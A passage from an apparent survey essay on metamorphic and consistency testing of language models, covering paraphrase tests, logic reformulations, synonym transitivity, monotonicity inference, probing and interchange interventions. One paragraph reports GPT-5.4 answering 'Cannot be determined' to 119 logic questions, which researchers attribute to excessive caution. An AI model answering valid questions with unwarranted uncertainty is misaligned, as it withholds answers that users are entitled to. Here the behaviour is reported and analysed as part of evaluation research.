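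The sample doesn't support multiplying 18% by 62% to conclude that the models were at fault in about 11% of tests. Cho and colleagues took about three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with a handful of violations counts as much toward the 62% as one with thousands. The true share among all 99,099 violations could be well above or below 62%.

Rerunning the tests doesn't remove the false alarms either. Of the violations caused by a bad transformation, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. This makes sense because a badly transformed question has the same flaw in every run, while a model's own mistakes depend partly on chance.

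Some testers filter the follow-up inputs automatically. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) uses a second model to estimate whether the original and altered texts each follow from the other, and discards altered text that is much less fluent. Chen and Besenk report that human judges mostly agreed that the accepted texts kept their labels, but two of their own examples give some reason for doubt. In one, "The acting was superb" becomes "The acting was good", and the filter scores the pair 0.74 out of 1 for equivalence, although good acting need not be superb. In the other, "a fresh perspective" becomes "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" and the pair scores 0.65, although the change could justify a different sentiment label.

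### Newer models and checked questions

More recent studies validate their questions more carefully and still find inconsistency. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest being GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, on paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but individual answers changed both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In the worst case, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict on the paraphrases for over 23% of questions, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases received conflicting verdicts.

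Faghih and colleagues filtered the paraphrases and then had people check about 1,250 pairs. Depending on the dataset, the checkers agreed that the two questions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases. However, the errors add up over a set. If, for example, each set had five paraphrases and faulty ones occurred independently, between 10% and 34% of the sets would contain at least one question that asks something slightly different. Many of these differences wouldn't affect the answer, so they probably don't explain most of the conflicts, but the 47% still partly reflects faulty paraphrases.

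Logic puzzles allow firmer expectations. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 base questions, each with four reformulations, and checked all of them by hand. One base question gives the model a rule (if it is raining, the ground is wet) and a fact (it is raining), and the model must decide whether the ground is wet. One reformulation replaces the rule with its logically equivalent contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Another words the question as "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?"

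Even here, Gu and Chen assigned the expected answers case by case rather than by a mechanical rule, because negating a yes-or-no question usually reverses the answer, but not always. For example, suppose we know only that all dogs are mammals and that a certain animal is a mammal. The answer is no both to "Is it necessarily a dog?" and to "Can we rule out that it is a dog?"

In an April 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 86.6% of the families. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, had the same score on the base questions but got all five right in 60.3% of families. o4-mini, an older OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, reached 96.9%.

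Gu and Chen call this measure family consistency, but it is stricter than output consistency, because a model that gave five matching wrong answers would fail. Some gap between the two scores is inevitable. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get five out of five in about 86% of families, close to GPT-5.4's result. The pattern of errors is more informative. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98.7% of its answers right when the sentence was put into the passive voice, but only 72.4% when it was replaced with its contrapositive.

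One result depends on which answers the testers counted as correct. When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering, its score on questions with stacked negations rose from 50% to 94%, but its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the "all" and "some" questions, and Gu and Chen counted all 119 answers as wrong. They attribute these answers to excessive caution, which may well be right. However, caution is correct for some inferences of this kind. Traditional logic allows the step from "All A are B" to "Some A are B", but modern logic doesn't, because there may be no A. Whether this accounts for any of the 119 answers depends on how the questions were worded. Excluding this category raises the reasoning version's overall score from 86.6% to 97.7%.

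### Is synonymy transitive?

Manino and colleagues tested transitivity, an expectation that looks as safe as any in logic. They trained a multilingual model to say whether two words are synonyms, and whether one is a hypernym of the other, meaning a word for a broader class, as "animal" is for "dog". If v is 1 when the model accepts a pair and 0 when it doesn't, the condition for transitivity is

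if v(A, B) = 1 and v(B, C) = 1, then v(A, C) = 1.

They drew triples of words at random from a test set, kept those in which the model accepted the first two pairs, and looked at the third. These are the shares of violations:

| Language | Synonyms | Hypernyms |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.9% | 72.3% |
| German | 76.0% | 71.3% |
| Chinese | 61.0% | 60.6% |
| Italian | 65.9% | 74.1% |

Manino and colleagues conclude that the model fails to predict these relations transitively. This is a failure only if the relations themselves are transitive. In Pagin and Westerståhl's framework, synonymy is sameness of meaning, so it is transitive by definition. Dictionary synonymy is looser and not always transitive. "Shore" is a synonym of "bank", and "bank" of "lender", but "shore" is not a synonym of "lender". Even without ambiguity, meaning can shift along a chain of near-synonyms, as from "warm" to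 "hot" to "scorching". Ambiguity affects hypernyms too, since a tower crane is a crane and a crane is a bird, but a tower crane is not a bird. Strictly, the relation holds between senses of words, and this model receives only the words.

Such cases account for some violations, but probably not most. The way the triples were selected matters more. A model that judged each pair independently and accepted a share p of them would accept the third pair in a share p of the triples, so its violation rate would be 1 − p. That rate would be very high if the model accepted few pairs. Manino and colleagues' model accepted the third pair in 19% to 39% of cases. Those figures show a strong tendency towards transitivity if the model accepts only 5% of random pairs, but little or none if it accepts 30%. The paper doesn't give that share, so there is no baseline for judging the violation rates.

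As an invented example, suppose that 1% of random word pairs are synonyms, and that a model recognises half of them but also wrongly accepts 5% of the other pairs. Out of 10,000 pairs, the model accepts 50 of the 100 synonyms and 495 of the 9,900 other pairs, so about 9% of the pairs it accepts are real synonyms. If it accepts the first two pairs in a triple, the chance that both are real synonyms is then below 1%, assuming the two are independent.

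Almost every triple in such a test starts from at least one error. Suppose the model wrongly accepts "table" and "cloud" as synonyms, rightly accepts "cloud" and "haze", and rejects "table" and "haze". If synonymy is transitive, the three answers can't all be correct, so the tester is right to record a violation. But the third answer, which appears to cause the violation, is correct. If the model got better at rejecting such third pairs and nothing else changed, it would have more violations. High violation rates may therefore reflect a tendency to accept too many pairs more than an inability to connect one judgement with another.

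A tester could separate the two by using only triples whose first two pairs are known synonyms, but this requires labels again. It is easier to report how often the model accepts random pairs and compare that with how often it accepts the third pair.

Cho and colleagues list this strict relation in their catalogue but didn't run it. They did run a weaker NLI relation, number 79. If the model judges that A implies B and that B implies C, it must not judge that A contradicts C. In 3,013 tests the violation rate was 0.00 to two decimal places, which means 15 violations at most. Logic supports a stronger requirement, that A implies C. Under relation 79, a model passes even if it accepts that sprinting implies running and running implies moving, then says that sprinting and moving are unrelated. Manino and colleagues used different models and a different task, so the gap between almost no violations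 and their 61% to 81% can't be attributed to the choice of relation alone. Still, a relation this lenient could hardly detect the kind of failure that the strict one does.

One argument for the lenient version is that "implies" often means "makes very likely" in everyday use. If a man is playing a guitar on a stage, he is probably performing, and if he is performing, he probably has an audience. Each step is reasonable, but the doubt accumulates, so after enough steps "neutral" may be the best answer.

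### People as the standard

People are inconsistent too. Many would agree that a car seat is a seat and that seats are furniture, but hesitate to call a car seat furniture. Gu and Chen note that people also have trouble with negation, though much less than language models do. They base this comparison on earlier psychological research and did not give people the same questions. Terragni points out that human labellers may disagree about what counts as a correct answer to an open-ended task.

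How much human error should excuse a model's inconsistency depends on what the test is for. Someone who wants to use a model to check contracts needs its answers to agree, even on sentences that a lawyer might also misread, such as those with a triple negation.

The comparison with people matters more when the test is meant as evidence about how a system works. Fodor and Pylyshyn took people as their model of a systematic mind, and people lose track of stacked negations. If a mind with structured representations can fail such a question, the same failure in a language model doesn't show that it lacks them. A tester would want to know whether the difficulty goes away with more time or space to write out the steps, as it often does for people. GPT-5.4 does better on stacked negations when it reasons at length, which is similar in its outward behavior.

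Testers can also use human behaviour to correct an expectation that is too simple. Dankers and colleagues suggest looking at how people interpret phrases compositionally but, for some inputs, can also arrive at a meaning that the parts don't supply. A model that matched people would translate "kicked the bucket" literally when the context involved a real bucket and as "died" when the phrase was an idiom, so it would fail any test that required the same translation in every context.

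### Why testers use imperfect relations anyway

Software testers know that their relations for language are imperfect, but they point out that the relations still find faults that labelled data miss. Cho and colleagues used labelled datasets, so they could compare the two methods on the same tests. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because they are approximate.

| | First answer matches its label | First answer doesn't match |
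|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Violation | 11% | 10% |

The labels exposed more errors overall than the relations did. In 27% of tests, the model's first answer was wrong but the relation held, often because the model repeated its mistake on the follow-up input. The 11% of tests where the first answer was right but the relation failed are the reason to use metamorphic testing. The error in those tests is probably in the answer to the follow-up input, which had no label.

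This is 11% of all tests, although the paper's introduction describes it as 11% of the failures that traditional testing misses. Some of these are false alarms. If the 62% from the hand-checked sample applied here, real faults would make up about 7% of all tests. The actual figure may well be lower, because a false alarm is more likely where the model's first answer was right than where it was wrong. Even a few per cent would be thousands of faults that checking against the labels alone missed.

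Terragni recommends running the same relations whenever the model or the prompt changes and watching for a change in the failure rate. Bad test cases distort this comparison less because the same ones are present before and after. They are a bigger problem when someone compares the failure rates of two different relations, or reads a single rate as a measure of how systematic a model is, because those results include the tester's mistakes about the language as well as the model's.

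## Testing a hidden layer against the output

The relations described so far compare a model's outputs with one another. To test a hidden layer as well, a tester has to predict what information the layer should contain and how the output should depend on it. For most tasks, nobody knows enough to do this. For example, there is no accepted theory of what the middle layers of a classifier should hold when it reads "Light, cute and forgettable". But for one family of inferences, both predictions follow from logic, and Manino and colleagues use these inferences in their only test of a hidden layer.

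### Monotonicity

"I ate an apple" entails "I ate fruit", while "I ate no fruit" entails "I ate no apple". The first inference goes from a narrower word to a broader one, and the second goes the other way. The direction depends on the rest of the sentence, called the context, which can be written as a sentence with a gap, such as "I ate ___" or "I ate no ___".

Let f be a context, meaning a sentence with a blank, and let X be a kind of Y, as an apple is a kind of fruit. The context is upward monotone if f(X) always entails f(Y), and downward monotone if f(Y) always entails f(X). Words such as "not" and "no" create downward contexts. "Every" creates a downward context for the noun it modifies and an upward one for the rest of the sentence, so "Every dog ate an apple" entails both "Every poodle ate an apple" and "Every dog ate fruit". A downward context inside another downward context is upward,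 so "You can't live without strawberries" entails "You can't live without fruit". Some contexts, such as "This is a small ___", are neither upward nor downward.

Linguists have detailed rules for working out the direction of a context from the words in it. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, skip these rules and treat the whole context as one unit with one label, upward or downward. Whether the second sentence follows from the first then depends on only two things, the direction of the context and the relation between the two words:

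| | Narrower word first (apple, fruit) | Broader word first (fruit, apple) | Unrelated words (apple, gun) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward: "I ate ___" | Entailed | Not entailed | Not entailed |
| Downward: "I ate no ___" | Not entailed | Entailed | Not entailed |

This suggests that a compositional model might determine the relation between the words and the direction of the context, then combine the two. A tester can then look for the relation in a hidden layer and check whether the output depends on it as the table specifies.

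### Pairwise compositionality

Manino and colleagues divide the network into two stages. The first turns the input x into a hidden representation z, and the second turns z into the output y:

z = f(x), y = g(z).

Any layered network can be divided like this, so the division alone tests nothing. The test is in a condition that links the two stages:

P_hid(z₁, z₂) ⇒ P_out(y₁, y₂).

Like pairwise systematicity, this relation has two source inputs, but it has no follow-up inputs because the tester compares two stages of the same computation rather than transforming the text. For natural language inference, the test goes as follows.

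1. The tester takes one context and two word pairs, say "I ate no ___" with (fruit, apple) and with (apple, fruit). Each word pair gives one input, which consists of two sentences.
2. The tester runs the model on both inputs and records the vectors for the inserted words in the second-to-last layer. These are z₁ and z₂.
3. A linear probe, trained beforehand on such vectors, gives each input a score s_hyp for how strongly the vectors indicate that the first word is the broader one (a hypernym of the second).
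4. The model's output gives each input a score s_ent for entailment.
5. The tester checks that the two scores put the inputs in the right order.

In a downward context, the broader-first pair is the one that gives an entailment, so the orders should match:

s_hyp(z₁) > s_hyp(z₂) if and only if s_ent(y₁) > s_ent(y₂).

In an upward context, the two scores should rank the pairs in opposite orders. With "I ate ___", (fruit, apple) should still get the higher hypernymy score but the lower entailment score.

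Comparing the orders requires no labels, but the tester needs labelled word pairs to train the probe and has to know the direction of every context. The test therefore loses part of the usual advantage of metamorphic testing.

### The experiment and its verdict

Manino and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa that its developers had fine-tuned for NLI on MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. They combined 292 word pairs with 211 contexts to make about 9 million test cases. The probe identified broader-first pairs with 98.8% accuracy. The relation failed in 31.2% of tests with upward contexts, 51.9% of tests with downward contexts, and 40.6% of all tests.

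They conclude that the model does not behave compositionally. They describe the overall rate as "barely below random chance" (0.5) and say any deviation from it can be interpreted as noise.

The rates vary too much between contexts for that. They run from 0.246 for "Some ___ bloom in spring and others in autumn" to 0.613 for a long sentence that begins "So there is no dedicated ___ for every entity". If the two orders were unrelated and the 292 word pairs were independent, a context's rate would usually fall within about 0.04 of 0.5. The pairs are not fully independent, since some share words, but this can hardly account for a rate of 0.246. The overall figure averages upward contexts, where the two scores are clearly related, and downward contexts, where on average they are not.

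Many of the inputs were also strange. The nine million cases come from putting every word pair into every context, whether or not the words fit. For example, one context is "There are some old houses in this ___", and one word pair is (potatoes, animals). Erratic scores on "There are some old houses in this potatoes" are not clear evidence that a model has failed.

The probe's accuracy should also be interpreted with care. A linear probe that takes two vectors of 1,024 numbers each can fit almost any labelling of 292 points. If the same word pairs appeared in both the training and test data, the probe may have partly memorised which words go together. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers divided the data.

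### How ties affect the violation rate

A more basic difficulty is that the test compares rankings even where logic gives no reason to rank one pair above another. In an upward context, neither (fruit, apple) nor (tree, pine) gives an entailment, so a perfect model may score either one slightly higher. The probe may also be slightly more confident about one than the other, although fruit is no more a hypernym of apple than tree is of pine. The test still requires the model and the probe to rank the two pairs in the same order.

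As an illustration, suppose that a third of the word pairs are broader-first, a third narrower-first and a third unrelated. Suppose also that the probe and the model both classify every input correctly, but that their scores within each class are in random order. The probe has two classes, broader-first and everything else. The model's two classes are entailed and not entailed. The test would then give these results:

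| The two word pairs compared | Share of tests | Violations, upward | Violations, downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broader-first, one narrower-first | 2/9 | None | None |
| One broader-first, one unrelated | 2/9 | Half | None |
| One narrower-first, one unrelated | 2/9 | Half | Half |
| Both of the same kind | 3/9 | Half | Half |
| All tests | 1 | 7/18, or 0.39 | 5/18, or 0.28 |

On this assumption, a model that never makes a mistake could violate 39% of the upward tests. The model in the experiment violated 31%, which is therefore not evidence of failure. It violated 52% of the downward tests, which is far above 28% and still counts as a failure.

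The violation rate expected from a perfect model depends on the mix of word pairs, which the paper doesn't give. The nearest figures come from a related dataset, NLI-XY, in which about 41% of the examples are broader-first, 41% narrower-first and 18% unrelated. With that mix, a perfect model would violate 0.33 of the upward tests and 0.26 of the downward ones. With no unrelated pairs, both rates would be 0.25, and the upward result of 0.312 would include some real errors. The upward result is compatible with perfect classification if at least about 13% of the pairs are unrelated and the rest are split evenly between broader-first and narrower-first. The downward result is a failure under any of these mixes.

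These figures are not a lower limit either, because a sensible model's scores are not random within a class. "I ate fruit" makes it fairly likely that I ate an apple, whereas "I ate potatoes" gives no reason to think I ate animals. A model could reasonably give the first inference a higher entailment score, although neither is valid. The upward test counts this as a violation, because (fruit, apple) has the higher hypernymy score and so should have the lower entailment score. If a model always ranked unrelated pairs last, its upward rate in the illustration would rise from 0.39 to 0.50, even though it still classified every inference correctly.

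If the direction of the context had no effect on the model's scores, they would follow the same pattern in upward and downward contexts. Since the test requires opposite orders in the two, the violation rates would add up to 1, and the downward rate would be about 0.69. The observed downward rate of 0.52 is well below that, so the scores seem to respond somewhat to negation. In "There was no ___", the simplest downward context the paper lists, the rate was 0.374, much better than chance. In the long sentence, which is also a downward context, the rate was 0.613, so the order there tends to be wrong.

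A tester could avoid most of these difficulties by comparing only broader-first pairs with narrower-first pairs. Logic determines which of the two should have the higher entailment score in every context, and a comparison counts as a violation if the other one scores higher. A perfect model would have a violation rate of 0, and random scores would give a rate of 0.5. A model that treated every context as upward would have a rate of 0 in upward contexts and 1 in downward ones.

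### Does the model represent the context?

The experiment tests a hidden layer for only one of the two intermediate results, the relation between the words. The tester supplies the other, the direction of the context. *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) tested for both in several models, including the same version of RoBERTa.

The NLI-XY dataset was built for this purpose. Each example has separate labels for the direction of its context, the relation between its words, and whether the second sentence follows. The dataset matches singular and plural words to suitable contexts, but it includes absurd sentences to test whether models still follow the logic. For example, "I did not swim in a person" entails "I did not swim ...". No context or word pair appears in both the training and test data of the probes, so a probe can't succeed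 just by remembering them.

They also checked how easily each probe could memorise. John Hewitt and Percy Liang had proposed in 2019 that researchers train a second probe on the same vectors with random labels. In this control task, every occurrence of the same word pair gets the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. A probe is selective if it does well on the real task and badly on the control task. The following figures are the accuracies of the most selective probes, before and after researchers trained RoBERTa further on HELP, a dataset with many downward inferences:

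| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with HELP |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the context's direction (two classes) | 59% | 84% |
| Probe for the relation between words (three classes) | 84% | 76% |
| The model's own answers on NLI-XY | 59% | 81% |

The original model's vectors for the inserted words therefore contain a lot of information about how the words are related but little about the direction of the context. Guessing the direction would give an accuracy of about 50%.

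The model's own accuracy of 59% fits two explanations. On the NLI-XY test set, a model that treated every context as upward and made no other mistakes would get about 60% right, and so would a model that always answered "not entailed". Rozanova and colleagues distinguish between the two explanations by plotting the errors separately for each context and word pair. The models trained on MNLI alone consistently follow the relation between the words and treat downward contexts as upward.

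The two studies measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the signs of sensitivity to negation in the metamorphic test. The metamorphic test compares scores, and a "no" in the sentence may lower an entailment score without changing the answer. The datasets also contain different mixes of contexts.

### Changing the words and the context separately

A later study, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024), checked the same account using only the model's answers. It changed either the word pair or the context of an NLI-XY example and kept the other fixed. Some changes should reverse the correct answer and others should not affect it. For example, "There's a cat on the pc" entails "There's a cat on the machine", but after the word pair is changed, "There's a cat on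 the tree" does not entail "There's a cat on the fruit tree".

The researchers started from 400 examples for the changes of context and did the same for the changes of words. This produced about 49,000 changes of words and 35,000 changes of context. They then counted how often each model changed its answer. These are the results for words:

| Model | Changed its answer when it should | Changed its answer when it shouldn't |
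|---|---|---|
| BERT, a smaller model, trained on SNLI | 35% | 34% |
| RoBERTa, trained on MNLI | 61% | 34% |
| RoBERTa with HELP | 75% | 28% |

SNLI is another collection of labelled sentence pairs. BERT hardly distinguished between the two kinds of change, while RoBERTa clearly did.

When the researchers changed the context instead, the models trained only on general collections such as MNLI mostly failed to change their answers where they should have. RoBERTa, among the least sensitive, changed its answer slightly less often when the new context required a change than when it didn't. Further training on three more collections did not help, but training on HELP did, so the original failure probably had more to do with the content of the training data than with the amount. However, training on HELP also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI from 94% to 67%, counting answers only as "entailed"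 or "not entailed".

The earlier version of this study, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023), suggests that RoBERTa may answer "entailed" whenever the first sentence has the narrower word and the second has the broader one, whatever the context. That would explain the high accuracy of the relation probe, the low accuracy of the direction probe and the pattern of errors.

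The researchers call their changes interventions, but they changed the text, not the hidden representations. Their results show which features of the input affect the answer. They don't show where the network represents those features, or whether it represents them as separate parts.

### Information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

A probe can easily read the relation between the words from RoBERTa's vectors, and RoBERTa's answers depend on that relation. As with grammatical number, though, the model may not compute its answers from the information that the probe found, and there are several possible reasons why.

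The information may be a by-product of earlier training, since a network first trained to predict missing words can keep information from that stage after it is fine-tuned for a different task. The probe may also detect only something that correlates with the property, such as word frequency, since broader words tend to be more common.

The probe and the classifier also read different vectors. RoBERTa's classifier reads only the last-layer vector of a special token at the start of the input. Manino and colleagues' probe reads the vectors of the inserted words one layer earlier, and these can affect the answer only through what the last layer passes on to the start token. If the start token's vector already contained the relation in an earlier layer, the words' vectors might still contain it without having any further effect on the answer, and the probe would be just as accurate.

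This also limits what passing a test of pairwise compositionality could show. If the order of the probe scores always matched the order of the entailment scores, the model might be using the information in z, but both scores might instead depend separately on the same words.

Researchers can connect a probe to the model's own computation by comparing their weights. Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, did this with words such as "any" and "ever", which mostly need a downward context. "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is fine, but "Mary ate any cookies" is not. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, on Wikipedia articles. A linear probe then distinguished downward from upward contexts with 97% accuracy, using the vector just before "any" or a similar word would appear.

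The network predicts the next word from that same vector. For each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary, it has a list of weights that defines a direction in the space of vectors. The probe has such a direction too. Jumelet and colleagues ranked all the words by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and found that 11 words of the "any" type had a median rank of 9. The network's prediction of "any" therefore relies on nearly the same information that the probe uses to recognise a downward context.

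This is much better evidence of use than the probe's accuracy, but it concerns word choice rather than inference. Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the networks have learned which inferences these contexts allow or some other property the contexts share.

### Removing information from a vector

A more direct test is to delete the information, as in the experiments on subject–verb agreement. In *amnesic probing*, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020, researchers train a linear probe, find the directions it relies on, and set the vectors' components along those directions to zero. They then train a new probe on what remains and repeat until probes do no better than always guessing the most common class. Finally, they feed the altered vectors back into the model.

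Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, applied this to the start token's last vector, the only one that the classifier reads. Natural logic is a good setting for checking the method itself, because the right answer depends on exactly two properties. If a model gets its answers from those properties, deleting them should ruin its accuracy. These are the results for RoBERTa with HELP, which got 79.8% of NLI-XY right before any deletion:

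| Information removed | Probe accuracy before and after | Change in the model's accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the words | 81%, 40% | +0.1 |
| Direction of the context | 88%, 41% | −0.1 |
| Both together | 64%, 21% | +0.3 |
| The correct answer itself | 78%, 41% | −1.6 |

The model does just as well without the words' relation or the context's direction, but the last row shows that the usual conclusion, that it uses neither, is unjustified. The researchers deleted what their probes could read about whether the second sentence follows, and the model still answered almost as well as before, so it must have been getting that information from somewhere in the vector. Deleting the correct answer caused a large drop, of 16.5 points, in only one of the five models.

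Rozanova and colleagues think the vectors are too redundant for the method. The probes have only two or three classes to distinguish, so they remove few of the 1,024 directions, and the rest may contain the same information in a form the model can still use. In their control experiments, removing small numbers of random directions made no difference, and the model sometimes kept its full accuracy with as few as three random directions left.

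The information could also remain in a form that linear probes can't detect. Rozanova and colleagues discount this because the classifier's last layer is linear, but RoBERTa's standard classifier has a small non-linear layer before the last one, so the possibility seems worth keeping open.

They therefore tried the opposite, which they call *mnestic probing*. They kept only the directions that the probes had found, adding them back step by step. Accuracy rose sharply after the first few directions for the correct answer and for the two properties combined, and almost as sharply for the relation between the words. With random directions, accuracy jumped erratically. For the direction of the context, accuracy did not rise much faster than with random directions, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the model depends on what that probe found.

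This shows that the directions for the words' relation are enough to recover much of the model's performance, but not that the model normally relies on them. Those directions may also carry other information correlated with the relation. Still, the two methods together show that unchanged accuracy after a deletion is not evidence that the model never used the deleted property, though it is often treated as evidence.

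### Swapping vectors between sentences

Deleting information tests only whether the model needs it. The theory of monotonicity makes the more specific prediction that replacing one word relation with the opposite one should reverse the answer. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested this prediction in BERT.

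They wrote 2,678 examples, each a pair of sentences that differ by one word. In 1,202 of them, that word comes after "not". A BERT model trained on SNLI got 94.4% of the examples without "not" right, but only 2.2% of those with it. Guessing would get about 50% right, so BERT was almost always applying the upward rule. Only 38 examples in SNLI have a negation in both sentences, so the model had few examples from which to learn anything else.

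Geiger and colleagues then trained BERT on some of the examples with "not" and tested it on others with different swapped words. It got 90% of these right while keeping its accuracy on SNLI. BERT had seen the words in other sentences, but not these word pairs with a negation, so it could not simply have memorised the answers. But they regard this as weak evidence about the model's internal structure, because solving such a task does not guarantee that a model has any particular structure.

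They wrote down the procedure that they expected BERT to have learned:

1. Find the relation between the two swapped words and store it.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the relation.
3. Return the result as the answer.

The study considered 36 places where the relation could be stored, namely the vectors for the two swapped words and the start token in each of BERT's 12 layers. Probes could decode the relation with high accuracy and selectivity from 34 of them. The procedure needs to store the relation only once, so a probe may do little to narrow down where it is stored.

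To find out where BERT uses the relation, they ran the model on one example, replaced the vector at one location with the vector from the same location in another example, and let the computation continue. They call this an *interchange intervention*. Suppose the first example has "not" and the words (trees, elms), so its second sentence follows from its first. They then insert a vector from an example with (pugs, dogs), in which the relation is reversed. If the vector stores the relation, and the model uses it as the procedure requires, the answer should change from "entailment" to "neutral".

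When the two examples have the same relation, the answer should stay the same, even if one example is about trees and the other about dogs. A vector that stored only a word's identity would often fail this check, because dogs and elms are not related in the required way.

After some trial runs, Geiger and colleagues chose the third-layer vector of the swapped word in the second sentence. They performed the swap for every pair of examples, about 7 million times, then searched for sets of examples within which every swap had the predicted result. They found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had had random effects, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 examples would have been less than one hundred-millionth.

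In the largest set, the procedure correctly predicts the result of all 9,604 possible swaps. This is much more specific evidence than a matching order of scores, because the researchers changed the supposed intermediate result and the answer changed accordingly. But the set contains less than 4% of the examples, and the researchers selected it after seeing the results. Larger sets may exist, since they tested only one location thoroughly and their search was not exhaustive. They conclude that BERT "at least partially" embeds the theory.

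The largest set covers only 13 of the 69 narrower words in the dataset, and Geiger and colleagues describe it as a coherent area of meaning. A simpler explanation is therefore possible. If all the examples in a set were about dogs, say, a vector that stored just the word "animal" or "poodle" could produce many of the predicted answers, because the inserted word would still be related to the word in the first sentence. Swaps between examples about unrelated things give better evidence, and a stronger test would predict the results of these swaps for sentences not used to choose the set.

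## What a passed test shows

Manino and colleagues found that adding the same sentence to two film reviews left their order unchanged in at least 90% of pairs. A much cruder program than RoBERTa would manage 100%. Suppose it gives each word a fixed number of points, such as 2 for "brilliant" and −2 for "dull", and scores a text by adding them up. If x + t is the review x with the text t added, then

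s(x + t) = s(x) + s(t).

The difference between two reviews after the addition is therefore

s(x₁ + t) − s(x₂ + t) = [s(x₁) + s(t)] − [s(x₂) + s(t)] = s(x₁) − s(x₂).

Since the difference stays the same, so does the ranking. This program never violates pairwise systematicity, whatever the reviews or the tester's additions to them. Yet it ignores word order. It gives "funny, not dull" and "dull, not funny" the same score, and it can't distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

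A program that gives every text the same score also passes, because the relation applies only when one review scores higher than the other.

So a model can pass the test perfectly without representing who did what to whom, or even whether a review is favourable. This doesn't show that RoBERTa works like either program. Its violations are good evidence that it does more than add up points, because adding up points produces none. The cruder program gets the better result here, so a low violation rate is a poor measure of how much linguistic structure a model contains.

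The additive program is even compositional in Montague's sense, because the score of a text depends only on the scores of its parts, and the operation F that combines them is addition. But addition gives the same result in either order, so the program does not assign different roles to the parts.

A tester can detect both programs with small changes to the test. To detect the constant program, the tester can report how often two reviews get different scores. To detect the additive program, the tester needs to add text whose effect depends on the review it is attached to. For example, putting "None of the following is true:" in front of both reviews should usually reverse their order. The additive program would never reverse the order, so it would fail this test.

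### Lists that contain every answer

Some mechanisms with no internal structure answer every question correctly, so no change to the test would detect them. The smallest example is the lookup table for Goodale and Mascarenhas's four-sentence language. The table would work just as well with three entries, so four correct answers show that a system behaves systematically, but not that anything inside it guarantees this.

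A table works well for storing four sentences but not for storing many. With n names and r relations, there are n²r sentences of the form aRb. The table needs an entry for each, while a system that combines parts needs n + r words and a rule. For 1,000 names and 100 relations, the table needs 100 million entries, while the combining system needs 1,100 words and the rule.

The philosopher Ned Block describes an extreme version of the table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argues against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever a person types. People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, and Block imagines a team that writes down every one in which the second party's replies are sensible. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. Each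 further remark narrows the list. The machine replies sensibly for the whole hour but, in Block's view, has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

This machine only has to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it, because a definition of intelligence fails if any conceivable case meets it without being intelligent. The practical obstacle is the number of possible conversations. Block discusses an estimate with 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

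That is a fair reply about a definition, but a tester wants to know which mechanism produced an actual model's answers. The tester can rule out any mechanism that can't fit inside a computer.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, worked out the size of the table in more detail. Even if the person typing must mostly use the 10,000 commonest words and stay within 500 characters, there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ in the smallest units that physicists use. For a conversation of 50 exchanges, McDermott puts the table at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. (Multiplying the figures out gives more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰, but nothing depends on the difference.)

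Block suggests that programmers might find tricks to shrink the table. McDermott answers that a program with enough tricks is no longer a trivial table. Suppose the person says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat the name. A complete table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer can merge these branches by storing the name in a slot and copying it out later. McDermott is writing about intelligence, but his example also applies to systematicity. A slot that any name can fill is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by a constituent. So at least one natural way of shrinking the table adds some of the structure that the table was supposed to lack.

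Language models are much too small to be tables of this kind. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that is not in their training data, and that researchers have found limits to how much models can memorise.

A rough calculation shows how a test can use such limits. With 100,000 nouns and 10,000 verbs, there are 10¹⁴ sentences of the form aRb. If a model correctly interprets all 1,000 sentences in a random sample, a tester can be 95% confident that it would interpret at least 99.7% of the 10¹⁴ correctly. A model with three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in 16 bits, holds about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits. That is far too few to store 10¹⁴ separate entries, so the model must be using something that many sentences have in common.

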